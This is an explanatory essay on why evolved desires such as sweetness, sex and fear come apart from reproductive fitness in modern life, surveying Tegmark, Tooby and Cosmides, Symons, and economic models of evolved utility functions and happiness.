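# Evolved feelings and reproductive fitness: how they come apart in modern life, and whether human goals have a single target

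## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Hunger, lust, fear, pain and affection evolved by natural selection, the process by which inherited traits spread through a population when individuals with them leave more descendants than others do. Acting on these feelings once tended to keep people alive and help them raise children, but in modern conditions it often does not. Since the 1980s, anthropologists, psychologists and others have argued about whether people still behave in ways that spread their genes and, if they do not, what they are pursuing.

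Diet soda is a small example of this. Sugar contains energy, which was often scarce in the human past, so people who liked sweet things ate more of what kept them alive. An artificial sweetener supplies the taste without the energy. Someone who reads the label and picks a diet soda because it has no calories is making no mistake, yet she gets none of the benefit that explains why humans like sweetness. She presumably wants the taste and also wants not to gain weight, and it is hard to name one further goal that both of these serve. Contraception is a similar case with larger consequences. Sex evolved to be pleasant because it led to children, and couples who use contraception keep the pleasure while preventing the children.

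In *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on artificial intelligence, the physicist Max Tegmark draws a general conclusion from cases like these: "human behavior strictly speaking doesn't have a single well-defined goal at all." Most of the argument for this claim comes from biology, whose terms are easy to get slightly wrong.

### Selection, fitness and adaptation

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides derive natural selection from only three facts: organisms reproduce, offspring inherit their parents' design, and copying sometimes introduces a random change. Most changes are harmful, but a few improve the design's average ability to reproduce. Those become more common each generation, often until no alternative remains.

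Even a tiny reproductive advantage adds up over many generations. If one variant leaves 1.01 descendants per generation for every one that its rival leaves, the ratio between the two grows by a factor of 1.01ⁿ after *n* generations, or about 21,000 after 1,000 generations. A survey of living families could easily miss a one per cent difference. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons argues against testing evolutionary claims by counting people's children, partly because effects too small to detect can still matter greatly over evolutionary time.

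*Fitness* is expected success in passing on genes. It is expected rather than actual success because fitness belongs to a design, not to an individual. If a man wins the lottery and raises eight children on the money, we can't infer anything from his luck about the fitness of people built like him. *Inclusive fitness* also counts effects on the reproduction of relatives, who are more likely than strangers to carry the same genes. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, the biologist George Williams says that selection favours a gene only for its average effectiveness in producing individuals who pass on more copies of it.

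An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments, whereas biologists ordinarily call a trait "adaptive" if it raises fitness now. A trait can be either one without being the other. Symons observes that the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone today. Symons also gives the less obvious example of fever. Suppose that fever helps mammals fight infection. A researcher who counted offspring might still find that the animals with the highest fevers had the fewest young, because they were the sickest. The count would be accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that fever had no function.

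*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) defines the *ancestral environment* of a trait as a statistical composite of all the conditions that affected that trait while selection was shaping it, weighted by their frequency and their effect on fitness. It therefore differs from trait to trait, and is not simply the savannah that popular accounts tend to picture. The ancestral environment of the human eye is much older than that of the capacity for language, and that of some herding peoples' ability to digest milk as adults is very recent. Many ancestral conditions, such as gravity and the temperature of the womb, still hold today. Calling an environment new for a species means only that at least one feature that matters to some adaptation now lies outside its historic range.

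A *proxy* is something an organism responds to or wants that was correlated with fitness when the response evolved. Sweetness is a proxy for energy. Organisms have to rely on proxies because they can't perceive fitness when they act. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of an infant whose body devotes 12 rather than 14 per cent of its metabolism to the immune system. The difference may affect how many children that person has at age 42, but nothing in the infant's body could detect that effect.

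The last distinction is between the *ultimate* explanation of a trait, which is why it evolved, and the *proximate* explanation, which is what moves the organism now. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children used to grow up together in small groups from infancy, and Tooby and Cosmides report that they later showed little sexual interest in one another. The proximate explanation is a mechanism that reduces later attraction between people who spend their first years in close company. The ultimate explanation is that children who grew up side by side in the ancestral environment were usually siblings, whose offspring would have run a higher risk of inherited disease. The kibbutz children were not siblings, so the mechanism ruled out suitable partners. None of them needed to think about inbreeding for the mechanism to work. The explanation also doesn't depend on whether the avoidance raised or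 lowered the number of children anyone had.

### Tegmark's argument in six steps

Tegmark first published most of the argument in a short paper about machines, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He warns that if people can understand the "goal" that shaped them and then work around it, a sufficiently intelligent machine might do the same with the goal its makers gave it. The seventh chapter of the book expands the part about humans.

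1. **Selection favoured replication.** The best copiers displaced the rest, so any organism alive today comes from a long line of successful reproducers. Tegmark calls replication evolution's "only fundamental goal".
2. **Limited brains needed rules of thumb.** No animal has the information, the time or the brainpower to work out which action would leave it the most offspring. Tegmark takes the term "bounded rationality" for this from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. What evolved was a "hodgepodge of heuristic hacks" that usually worked: eat when hungry, drink when thirsty, seek sex, avoid what hurts or tastes bad.
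3. **People experience those rules as feelings.** Hunger and thirst protect against starvation and dehydration, pain protects the body from damage, lust leads to procreation, and love and compassion lead people to help relatives and those who help them in return.
4. **The rules fail in settings unlike those in which they evolved.** Rats eat tasty poison, and moths follow a female scent into a glue trap. In people, a craving for calories has contributed to obesity. The desire to procreate took the form of a desire for sex and not of a desire to donate sperm or eggs, although donation can produce more babies with less effort.
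5. **People are loyal to the feelings and not to the genes.** They can know perfectly well why they feel lust or crave sweets, find the genetic reason rather banal, and arrange to have the reward without the consequence.
6. **So human behaviour has no single well-defined goal.**

The 2014 paper contains the first five steps in some form, but not the sixth. It uses the term "emotional preferences" where the book uses "feelings".

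Steps 4 and 5 look alike but differ in whether the animal understands what is happening. The moth in the glue trap doesn't, whereas the person who buys condoms does. Tegmark stresses that when feelings work against having babies, it is "not necessarily by accident or because we get tricked". But describing the brain as "rebelling" against its genes is an exaggeration. In Tegmark's own examples, the person wants to avoid raising fifteen children or putting on weight. Those wants presumably have evolutionary histories of their own, so the examples describe some evolved wants winning against others.

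Steps 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Observation of animals, fossils, brains and birth records could in principle refute them, and the first is about as secure as anything in biology, provided "goal" is only shorthand for what selection tends to produce. (The ethologist John Richer thinks Tegmark forgets that it is shorthand: Richer (2021), in *Will AI Create a New Form of Life*, charges the book with confusing a function with a goal.)

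Step 3 combines an empirical hypothesis with a philosophical claim. The hypothesis that selection shaped emotional states has a research literature behind it. *Evolutionary explanations of emotions* (1990), for instance, treats each emotion as a specialised state that raised fitness in a particular kind of situation, and matches subtypes of fear to different kinds of threat. The claim that a feeling *is* a rule of thumb as perceived from the inside belongs to the philosophy of mind, and it is simplified. For Tooby and Cosmides, an emotion such as sexual jealousy reorganises attention, memory, physiology and motives together, which is much more than a rule about what to pursue.

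Step 5 is also mixed. Anyone can observe that people knowingly use contraception, but "loyal" is not a term from physiology. Tegmark also calls feelings the "ultimate authority", which could mean either that feelings determine what people do or that people are right to let them. The chapter's evidence bears only on the first reading.

Step 6 is philosophical, and it does not follow from the first five steps as they stand. Tegmark's stated reason is that feelings implement rules of thumb that "aren't appropriate in all situations". This shows that people do not maximise replication, but they could still be maximising something else. A creature that cared only about sweetness, for example, would choose saccharine and reproduce poorly, yet it would have a single, clear goal. For the conclusion to follow, the "hodgepodge" in step 2 must consist of several feelings that do not add up to a common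 quantity, such as pleasure, that behaviour serves overall. The chapter asserts that there are several feelings but never argues that they lack a common quantity of this kind.

The phrase is also ambiguous. It could mean that someone has several goals, each of them clear, or that they have nothing determinate enough to count as a goal. Here, a goal is well defined if it is specific enough to settle, for any two outcomes, which serves it better or whether they serve it equally. Tegmark's own standard in 2014 was far more demanding. Tegmark wrote that a truly well-defined goal for the entire future of life would specify the arrangement of every particle in the universe at the end of time. In the same paper, Tegmark counts winning a game of chess as well defined, since the context and the time span are known and limited. The book's denial is therefore best read as a claim about human behaviour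 taken as a whole, because people plainly have clear goals at particular moments.

Tegmark makes a smaller but common mistake just before the conclusion. He is right that human behaviour isn't strictly optimised for the survival of the species, but contraception isn't the reason. On Williams's account, selection works through competition among individuals and genes *within* a population, so it never optimised for the survival of the species.

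### Where the argument came from

Evolutionary anthropologists had argued over almost everything up to step 5 thirty years earlier. In 1986 Daniel Vining published an article on social versus reproductive success, which its subtitle called the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. Prosperous people in industrial countries were having far fewer children than they could afford, and fewer than many poorer families. This is a problem for the view that human beings are built to turn resources into descendants. Symons replied the next year in a commentary, *Reproductive success and adaptation* (1987), and set out a full case in 1990.

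The argument was aimed at researchers, often called Darwinian anthropologists, who studied whether people's present behaviour maximises their fitness. Some made very strong claims. Tooby and Cosmides quote Austin Hughes, who held that people can read their social situation, determine "with reasonable certainty" what would maximise their inclusive fitness, and do it. Others were subtler. Alexander (1990) argued that selection shapes how learning is patterned, as well as the basic ability to learn, so that people come equipped to make appropriate decisions about culture. If that were true in general, step 4 would be doubtful, because learning would keep correcting the rules as conditions changed.

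Part of Symons's answer was the example of smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Tobacco and cannabis had reached them recently, and about half the men and a third of the women smoked, with obvious damage to their health. The anthropologist Robert Bailey had known Efe to get a twelve-hour supply by walking four and a half hours to a village, working there for two hours and walking back the same day. Men who smoked were poorer, and poorer men had more trouble finding wives. Symons saw no reason to expect smoking to have a hidden benefit, which a researcher who expects behaviour to be adaptive would have to look for. The drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them, and the habit is interesting for what researchers can learn from it about those mechanisms.

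Symons and his allies had a stronger argument than the case of the Efe, which a defender of Alexander could call an exception. They argued that the effects of a behaviour today come too late to explain why the mechanism behind it exists. Even when people do behave adaptively, the explanation has to be that past selection built the mechanisms and that the present still resembles the past in the relevant way. Tooby and Cosmides could therefore accept, without weakening their argument, that the growth of the human population from five million to five billion in ten thousand years was an enormous reproductive success. They credited it to better food production and medicine, which could have hidden the failure of any number of other mechanisms. Their examples already included saccharine, magazine erotica, narcotics and the poor in India who sometimes sell their blood to buy cinema tickets. They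 wrote that if people maximise anything, they are "ancestral-environment fitness-cue maximizers".

The phrase that caught on came two years later, in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An *adaptation-executer* runs its evolved mechanisms whether or not they now raise fitness. The chapter gives the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of organisms as fitness-maximisers will ask how salting her eggs increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes her like salt, and how it suited the need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, the geological epoch in which most distinctively human traits took shape. They allow that some human mechanisms do pursue goals, such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant", but say that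 none has fitness as its goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, brought the idea to more readers in a 2007 essay that took its title from the phrase, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. His example is the taste bud, which fifty thousand years ago directed people to sugar and fat, the scarcest and most critical foods. Taste buds have not changed, though calories are now cheap and often harmful, and bread lacks micronutrients that leaves and nuts used to supply. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* remarks that if taste did track fitness, people on a rich modern diet would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Yudkowsky overstates the point when he claims that nobody deliberately trying to maximise genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless starving. One cookie barely reduces fitness, and refusing it may offend the host.

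In the more useful part of the essay, Yudkowsky compares the taste bud with a screwdriver, separating the cause, shape, consequence and meaning of each. The screwdriver's cause was an idea in a designer's mind, its shape is a fact about the metal, its consequence may be a cut hand, and its meaning depends on who picks it up, perhaps a murderer or a child who wants a chisel. The taste bud's cause is a long run of ancestors who liked sugar and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make a person want more of the same food. Its consequence today may be fewer dates and fewer children. Yudkowsky leaves the meaning of eating chocolate to the eater's moral philosophy. Tooby and Cosmides held that if people maximise anything, it is the cues that used to go with fitness. Tegmark starts from much the same biology and concludes that human behaviour has no single well-defined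 goal.

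## Why selection produces desires for things other than offspring

Tegmark's second step, that limited brains needed rules of thumb, explains why people don't calculate how each meal affects their reproduction, but not why they have an *intrinsic desire* for food, meaning a desire for it for its own sake and not as a means. A creature whose only intrinsic desire was to have descendants could use any number of shortcuts. It would still eat only because it believed that eating helped it have descendants, just as most people go to the dentist only because they believe it helps their teeth. If it read that sperm banks were looking for donors, it would promptly volunteer.

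Economists describe an agent's desires with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each option a number so that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected number. Since about 2000, a small group of economists has tried to explain why that number depends on food, warmth and sex when only offspring count in evolution. Their answers all rely on the difference between what an individual can find out in one lifetime and what selection can build into a body over thousands of generations.

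These economists usually explain this with a metaphor, which Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, credits to the economist Kenneth Binmore. In it, nature is an employer, the individual is an employee with local knowledge, and the utility function is the employee's contract. When these economists write that nature "knows" that food is good, they mean that ancestors who wanted food left more descendants than those who didn't.

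### Too few births to learn from

A creature that wants only descendants has to learn what produces them, most directly by trying things and counting its children. But in a population of constant size, each couple has only two children on average. Robson and Robalino (2025) show in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* how little an individual can learn from such a small sample. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities, so A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3. An individual who doesn't know this tries each option once, commits to whichever did better, and tosses a coin if they tie. A does better with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the individual ends up with A only two-thirds of the time.

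A rival with an inborn preference for A never makes this mistake. The experimenters will average 14/9 offspring, about 7 per cent fewer than the rival's 5/3. If the two types start in equal numbers, the rival type will be twice as numerous after ten generations. More experience improves the experimenters' choices only slowly. Even after ten trials of each option, which is more than most lives allow, an experimenter would still choose wrongly more than 6 per cent of the time.

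Meals come far more often than children, so an animal that judges its choices by food learns much faster. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, formalises this advantage in a theorem about a "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two levers whose odds the player doesn't know. Each pull yields some amount of food, and each amount of food brings offspring at a certain rate. The individual pulls the levers in turn, keeps a running total of the difference in utility between them, and settles on one once the difference is large enough. If the utility of each amount of food matches the rate of offspring it brings, this simple rule maximises expected offspring when the number of pulls is large. Conversely, an individual following any rule that did equally well whatever the odds would have to choose as if it used that utility function. The individual needn't know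 that food has anything to do with children, as long as it likes different amounts of food in the right proportions.

Robson compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue, which could look only a limited number of moves ahead and so had to score the positions it reached by the pieces left and their arrangement. The score for a bishop might come from statistics on many complete games. It replaces a calculation all the way to checkmate that no machine could carry out, and a taste for fat replaces a similar calculation.

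Inherited tastes can't replace learning altogether, because some facts don't last long enough for selection to act on them. In a foraging model by Robson and Robalino, a varied diet stays beneficial for many generations, while the best place to find each food keeps changing, so the best design is an animal that has fixed tastes but decides where to look. Tastes also need fewer instructions than hard-wired choices. Hard-wiring the right choice for every pair of 100 foods would take 4,950 instructions, whereas giving each food a number takes 100, plus the ability to compare numbers.

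The arguments so far don't quite rule out a creature that wants only descendants. Perhaps it could be born believing that food leads to children, so it would not have to learn this from its own few births.

### A built-in bonus for the act

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, agree that for an agent who fully understands how the world works, wanting only descendants is strictly better than also wanting food and sex. But that understanding is hard for evolution to supply. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection will favour the degree of liking that leads to the most descendants, however complicated the chemistry behind it. Mutation and selection would have to search through vastly more possibilities to build in the knowledge that carrots contain vitamin A, what vitamin A does in the body, and how that affects births. People also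 couldn't learn all this by trial and error quickly enough for it to be useful.

The model has a single decision in it, say whether to eat something. Afterwards the agent either succeeds, by surviving and reproducing, or fails. Success has probability *p* if the agent eats and *q* if it doesn't. The agent has only an imperfect signal of each probability and uses a rule, φ, to turn signals into estimates. Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, but eating also brings a built-in utility *y*, whatever happens later. Write Δ for the true gain from eating, *p* − *q*, and δ for the agent's estimate of that gain. The agent then eats exactly when

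y + δ > 0.

If *y* is zero, the agent eats only as a means to success. A positive *y* is a bonus that makes eating attractive in itself.

Suppose now that a mutation raises *y* very slightly. This changes the decision only where the agent was almost indifferent, which is where δ is close to −*y*. If eating in those cases improves the chance of success on average, the mutants do better and the larger bonus spreads. If eating makes success less likely there, a smaller bonus spreads. The bonus stops changing when

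E{Δ | δ = −y} = 0,

which means that the average true gain is zero in the cases where the agent is indifferent.

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent perceives it perfectly. The chance of success without eating is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. Its estimate of the gain is *t* whenever *p* lies *t* above the noise, and the average value of *p* in those cases is 1/2 + *t*/2. Subtracting the true *q* of 1/3 leaves

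E{Δ | δ = t} = 1/6 + t/2.

An agent without a bonus is indifferent at *t* = 0, where eating would raise its chance of success by 1/6, so it refuses food too often. That gain falls to zero at *t* = −1/3, so the best bonus is *y* = 1/3. Under the same assumptions, the agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time without the bonus and 52.5 per cent with it. An agent that knew the true *q* would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time.

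A better φ would not replace the bonus in this example, because the model requires the agent to apply the same φ to both signals. As long as a higher signal gives a higher estimate, an agent without a bonus will eat exactly when the first signal is higher than the second. If the agent could interpret each signal according to its source, and ignore the noise, it would need no bonus. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that real brains have more than one rule, but their argument requires only that brains have far fewer rules than situations.

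The bonus *y* corrects the agent's error at the point of indifference. There the agent believes that eating will lower its chance of success by 1/3, when on average it makes no difference, so the bonus is 1/3. Errors elsewhere don't affect *y*, since an agent who is convinced that eating is a good idea will eat with or without a slightly larger bonus. The bonus therefore doesn't measure how good eating is, which raises the chance of success by 1/6 on average. It also doesn't match the agent's average error, which is 1/6 because the agent's average estimate is zero.

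The correction can even go in the same direction as the average error. Suppose the expected true gain is 0.1 + 0.5δ. An agent whose estimates are usually around 0.4 is overrating food, because the true gain is then 0.3. Yet the best bonus is 0.2, which pushes the agent further towards eating, because it underrates food in the doubtful cases. The less informative an agent's estimates are, the larger this kind of bonus becomes, until the estimates have almost no effect on what the agent does. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can hold their eyes open for a few seconds, but the discomfort soon makes them blink, and it is hard to think of reliable information that would have made it a good idea to keep them open.

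Selection may also not produce a separate desire for an act that is important for reproduction. If people like sex and can see that courtship leads to it, they don't need a separate desire for courtship. On this account, people's enjoyment of sex suggests that our ancestors were better at working out how to get it than at estimating its effect on their reproductive fitness.

The same reasoning can explain why so many people fear snakes and so few fear mushrooms. An inborn fear is most useful where people would learn of the danger from experience too late. Suppose that crossing an infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and otherwise has no noticeable effect, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of the people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but nearly everyone who eats one survives and learns to avoid it. Someone who wrongly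 thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning, and has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand crossings.

### Desires that depend on the options

A single bonus for eating steak has to work in very different situations. A hunter deciding whether to set out usually has decent evidence about the herd and the dangers on the way. A diner who considers leaving his steak is relying on a belief that food will stay plentiful, and that belief can hold for many good years before a famine. A large bonus would send the hunter out on days when he should stay at home, but a small one would make the diner too ready to skip a meal.

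Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can do better with a second adjustment, a utility *z* for *not* eating food that the agent can see and smell. In their example, going without gives a 1/2 chance of success, and the agent's signal about this is again noise. Eating gives an average chance of 9/16 both on the hunt and at the table, and the agent perceives the actual chance. This ranges from 1/8 to 1 on the hunt but only from 3/8 to 3/4 at the table, so the agent's perception is more informative on the hunt. The best bonus for eating is 1/8 on the hunt and 3/8 at the table. If the bonus has to be 1/8 in both situations, a penalty of 1/4 for leaving a visible steak uneaten provides the rest of the incentive needed at the table.

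People with such a penalty feel worse after seeing food and refusing it than if they had never seen it. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of a bowl of cashews before dinner. Having no cashews in sight is best, eating them is second best, and looking at them without eating is worst. Even someone who is certain to resist has a reason to put the bowl away, which she would not have if the cashews only gave her another option. Her desires depend partly on what is in front of her, which makes it harder to say what her goal is.

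On this account, struggles with temptation could have been just as common in the ancestral environment, and useful there. A person's inner conflict over food is therefore not enough to show that the environment has changed, although people often cite such struggles as a symptom of modern life.

### Combining inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, treat the same problem with a different mathematical model that is easier to extend to a changed world. They begin with two designs that would work perfectly but that people don't have. In the first, people are born with all the relevant inherited information, so wanting only offspring would be enough. In the second, people are automatons whose utility function prescribes the right action for every possible piece of local information. Real people are somewhere in between. For example, nobody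 is born knowing that a mate with a compatible immune system makes for healthier children, but people appear to like the smell of such mates.

In their simplest example an agent chooses an action *x*, which could be how much food to store for the winter. The best amount is σ, which the agent doesn't know, and fitness falls with the square of the error:

y = −(x − σ)².

(The letter *y* now stands for fitness.) There are two clues to σ. The inherited signal *s* sums up ancestral conditions, and its errors have variance v_s. The agent never learns *s* as a fact, but selection can shape desires around it. The local signal *t* is what the agent observes, with errors of variance v_t. The errors are independent and average zero. The best use of the two signals is a weighted average, x = λs + (1 − λ)t, where

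λ = v_t / (v_s + v_t).

The inherited signal therefore gets more weight the less reliable the local one is. An agent who knows only *t* will nevertheless choose exactly this amount if its utility function is

U = y − (λ/(1 − λ))(x − s)².

The added term is a drive that makes the agent dislike any departure from the amount that used to be right, in addition to whatever it thinks about the effect on its offspring. The drive disappears (λ is zero) when local information is perfect, and it alone determines the agent's choice when local information is worthless. Rayo and Robson also prove, for a much wider class of problems, that a utility function consisting of offspring alone is almost never the best one.

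Suppose that v_s = 1 and v_t = 4, so that λ = 0.8 and the drive has a strength of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the inherited signal points to 10 units of food and the agent's own observations point to 15, an agent that wants only offspring will store 15. One with the drive will store 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11. Over many such decisions, the first agent loses an average of 4 units of fitness, which is the variance of its information, while the second loses 0.8. An automaton that always stored the inherited amount would lose 1. The agent with the drive does best because it combines its own observations with inherited information that it doesn't know it has.

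The mathematics also explains why people can fear one danger more than a greater one. Rayo and Robson describe a hiker on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are the greater danger overall. People seldom have a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so ancestral experience is enough to determine the response. They often have good reasons to cross a river, however, and it makes sense to leave that decision largely to the person on the bank.

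### When the best action moves

Rayo and Robson remark that their mechanism may no longer be the best one in modern conditions, and they mention contraception. In a later version of the paper (2013), they use the model to help explain the *demographic transition*, the fall in death rates and then in birth rates that accompanies modernisation. The winter-store example can be extended to illustrate how a good drive becomes a bad one, though the extension below is not one of their results.

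Let the best action move by a distance *d*, and suppose that the local signal follows the change while the inherited one stays where it was. An agent that wants only offspring goes by the local signal and still loses 4 on average. The agent with the drive gives a weight of 0.8 to a signal that is now off by *d*, so 0.8²d² is added to its loss, which becomes

0.8 + 0.64d².

| Shift *d* | Average loss with the drive | Average loss if the agent wants only offspring | Average loss if the agent always follows the inherited signal |
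|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6.56 | 4 | 10 |

The drive does worse than no drive once *d* exceeds √5, or about 2.24. For other variances the threshold is √(v_s + v_t). Below the threshold an outdated desire is still better than none, so a change in the environment does not by itself mean that people would reproduce more successfully without it. The threshold is lower when v_s is smaller, so a drive based on very reliable ancestral information becomes harmful after a smaller shift.

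A drive can also become harmful when knowledge improves and the world stays the same. If science made the local signal perfectly accurate while the drive kept its strength of 4, an agent that wanted only offspring would lose nothing. The agent with the drive would still be pulled four-fifths of the way towards the inherited signal and would lose 0.64 even if *d* were zero. At a shift of 3 it would lose 6.4, slightly less than the 6.56 it lost when it was poorly informed. The strength of the drive reflects how unreliable local information used to be, and learning more about nutrition doesn't change it.

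This agent knows how much food would be best for its offspring but stores a different amount because it also cares about something else. Tegmark's people likewise understand why they crave sweets and still crave them.

Samuelson and Swinkels draw practical advice from the idea that feelings contain information. Discomfort about a business deal is probably worth attending to, because knowing when to trust people mattered throughout human evolution. The urge to gain twenty pounds before winter deserves less weight, because the risk of starvation has changed for most of their readers. They add that people may understand what a feeling leads to and not want that result, so sex need not be good for you just because it is fun.

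### What the models leave open

Both models find the best possible utility function and assume that selection arrived at it. Rayo and Robson say that they do not model the evolutionary process. Samuelson and Swinkels go a little further by assuming that fitness has a single peak as the bonus varies, so a series of small mutations can reach it. Real traits may get stuck at a lower level of fitness. Rayo and Robson also concede that historical accident may explain why selection used built-in desires rather than another scheme that would have worked equally well. The models therefore give a good reason why such desires could outcompete a pure wish for descendants, but they don't show that selection had to produce them.

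The agents in both economic models want reproductive success as well as food. Samuelson and Swinkels note that placing no value on reproductive success would be strictly maladaptive, and Rayo and Robson's formula includes fitness as a term. Tooby and Cosmides, by contrast, held that no human mechanism has fitness as its goal. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Rayo and Robson point out that their utility function has no unique form, because one can rewrite it in terms of actions and circumstances without mentioning offspring. But that also means we can't use the model to determine whether people want descendants as such.

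Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, object that these economists consider only an individual's own reproduction and not inclusive fitness, without which much of human altruism is hard to explain. This is easy to correct for one person's decision about food, by counting a sister's children, suitably discounted, as part of that person's reproductive success, but harder when people's choices affect one another. Alger and Weibull (2019) review research on such interactions in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* and report that evolution favours purely self-interested preferences only when nobody can see anyone else's preferences and the population is large and well mixed. If people with a rare new preference meet each other more often than they would by chance, as they do when families stay in one place, selection favours preferences that include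 a "Kantian" concern for what would happen if others acted in the same way.

Korb and Brumley accept that built-in utilities make up for errors of prediction. Their main complaint is that Samuelson and Swinkels infer that the strength of a desire is unrelated to the fitness value of the act. This is unfair, because Samuelson and Swinkels say that acts of great value will tend to carry large utilities. It is also hard to learn much from the simulations that Korb and Brumley offer as a refutation. In the first set, the correlation between utility and fitness was about −0.01 when agents overrated an act and +0.01 when they underrated it. The chances of success also stayed constant throughout each run, a case Samuelson and Swinkels had set aside as trivial because selection can then simply reward the better act.

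Korb and Brumley speculate that organisms acted on feelings long before any of them could predict the consequences of an action, and Robson likewise puts preferences before advanced reasoning. If this is right, animals already had hunger and fear when they began to plan. Selection would not have started with a creature that wanted only descendants, and a wish for descendants would have had to evolve on top of the existing feelings and then displace them.

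The philosopher of economics Jack Vromen, Robson's most thorough critic, objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors ever faced anything like a two-armed bandit. The rule for playing it is also less simple than it looks, because the player has to keep an accurate running total while doing everything else it needs to do. An animal that remembered only its last result, and switched levers whenever that result was disappointing, might never stop switching, even with the ideal utility function. Vromen concludes that Robson assumes the utility function and instead explains why intelligence is an advantage.

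Vromen also thinks that Robson compares flexible utility-maximisers with the wrong alternative, automata that have a fixed response to everything. Evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides propose a third possibility, many specialised mechanisms that different cues switch on and off. These mechanisms can produce new desires as well as new beliefs, so there may be no fixed set of tastes for a general-purpose reasoner to act on.

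This objection weakens the case for the utility function more than it weakens the argument about information. A mechanism that makes people hungry when their stomachs are empty, or afraid when they see a snake, also uses ancestral experience that no individual could gather in a lifetime. It can do so even if hunger, fear and lust are not all measured on a single scale. Samuelson and Swinkels, like Rayo and Robson, assume that such a scale exists. Robson derives one, but only for an agent that performs ideally at one kind of task.

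## How pleasure, pain and fear steer behaviour

A hungry and thirsty animal with food on its left and water on its right has to choose which to approach first. A common proposal is that feelings settle the choice by putting unlike options on a single scale, so the animal drinks if the water attracts it more than the food does. The scale can do this without measuring fitness, as long as it usually ranks options by how much they used to contribute to fitness.

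Pleasure changes with the state of the body, an effect called *alliesthesia*. Food pleases less after a meal, when eating more would do much less good, and warmth is pleasant mainly to people who are cold. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes an experiment in which a bodily need quickly changed what attracted rats. The rats learned that a lever sliding out of the wall signalled a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank from the lever whenever it appeared. Researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies lose sodium overnight, which had never happened to them before. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled and licked it, before they had tasted the salt again. They had learned only bad things about that salt, so their experience can't explain the change, but an inherited response to sodium loss can.

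Feelings also train later choices. An older theory held that food is rewarding because it ends the unpleasant state of hunger. If so, rats should readily learn to press a bar that sends food directly into their stomachs. In one study that Berridge cites, they learned only if each delivery came with a taste of saccharin. Saccharin alone wasn't enough either, so the reward was not simply sweetness. In other studies the rats did learn, but they earned only about 30 per cent of the calories they would normally eat. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein went on eating their usual meals and became obese. Meeting a need seems to be a weak reward when the animal tastes nothing, and hunger works mainly by making food more attractive.

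Tegmark's third step was that people experience evolved rules of thumb as feelings. Berridge argues that the same processes can steer people even when they feel nothing. In one experiment, thirsty volunteers saw faces flashed too quickly to notice. After happy faces, they poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered more money for it, than after neutral ones. After angry faces, they did less of each. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change. If this is right, conscious feeling is only part of what steers people, and asking them how they feel won't reveal all of it.

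### Why satisfaction fades

People get used to a higher salary, and many are less pleased with it once they hear what their colleagues earn. In the economics paper *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005; final version 2007) derive both effects from two assumptions. The first is that happiness has limits, because a body can produce only so much feeling. The second is that people can't detect very small differences in how happy two options would make them, so when the difference is below some threshold, they choose more or less at random.

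Suppose a woman has to choose between two groves. One yields an average of 11 kilograms of fruit a day and the other 10, and luck makes each harvest vary with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 kilograms, the better grove would make her happier by only 0.01 on average. That is below an ε of 0.05, so she wouldn't notice the difference. Now suppose her happiness is 1 if she brings home at least 10.5 kilograms and 0 otherwise. The better grove reaches that mark on 60 per cent of days and the worse one on 40 per cent. The average difference in happiness is now 0.2, twenty times as large, so she notices it and chooses the better grove.

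Rayo and Becker prove that an all-or-nothing rule of this kind is the best one possible under their assumptions. If *y* is the result and ŷ the mark, happiness is

V(y) = 1 if y ≥ ŷ, and 0 if y < ŷ.

Harvests above the mark are more likely to come from the better grove, and harvests below it from the worse one. The two groves therefore feel as different as the limits allow when high harvests get the largest possible reward and low harvests get the smallest. As ε shrinks towards zero, the best mark approaches the average result of the best available action.

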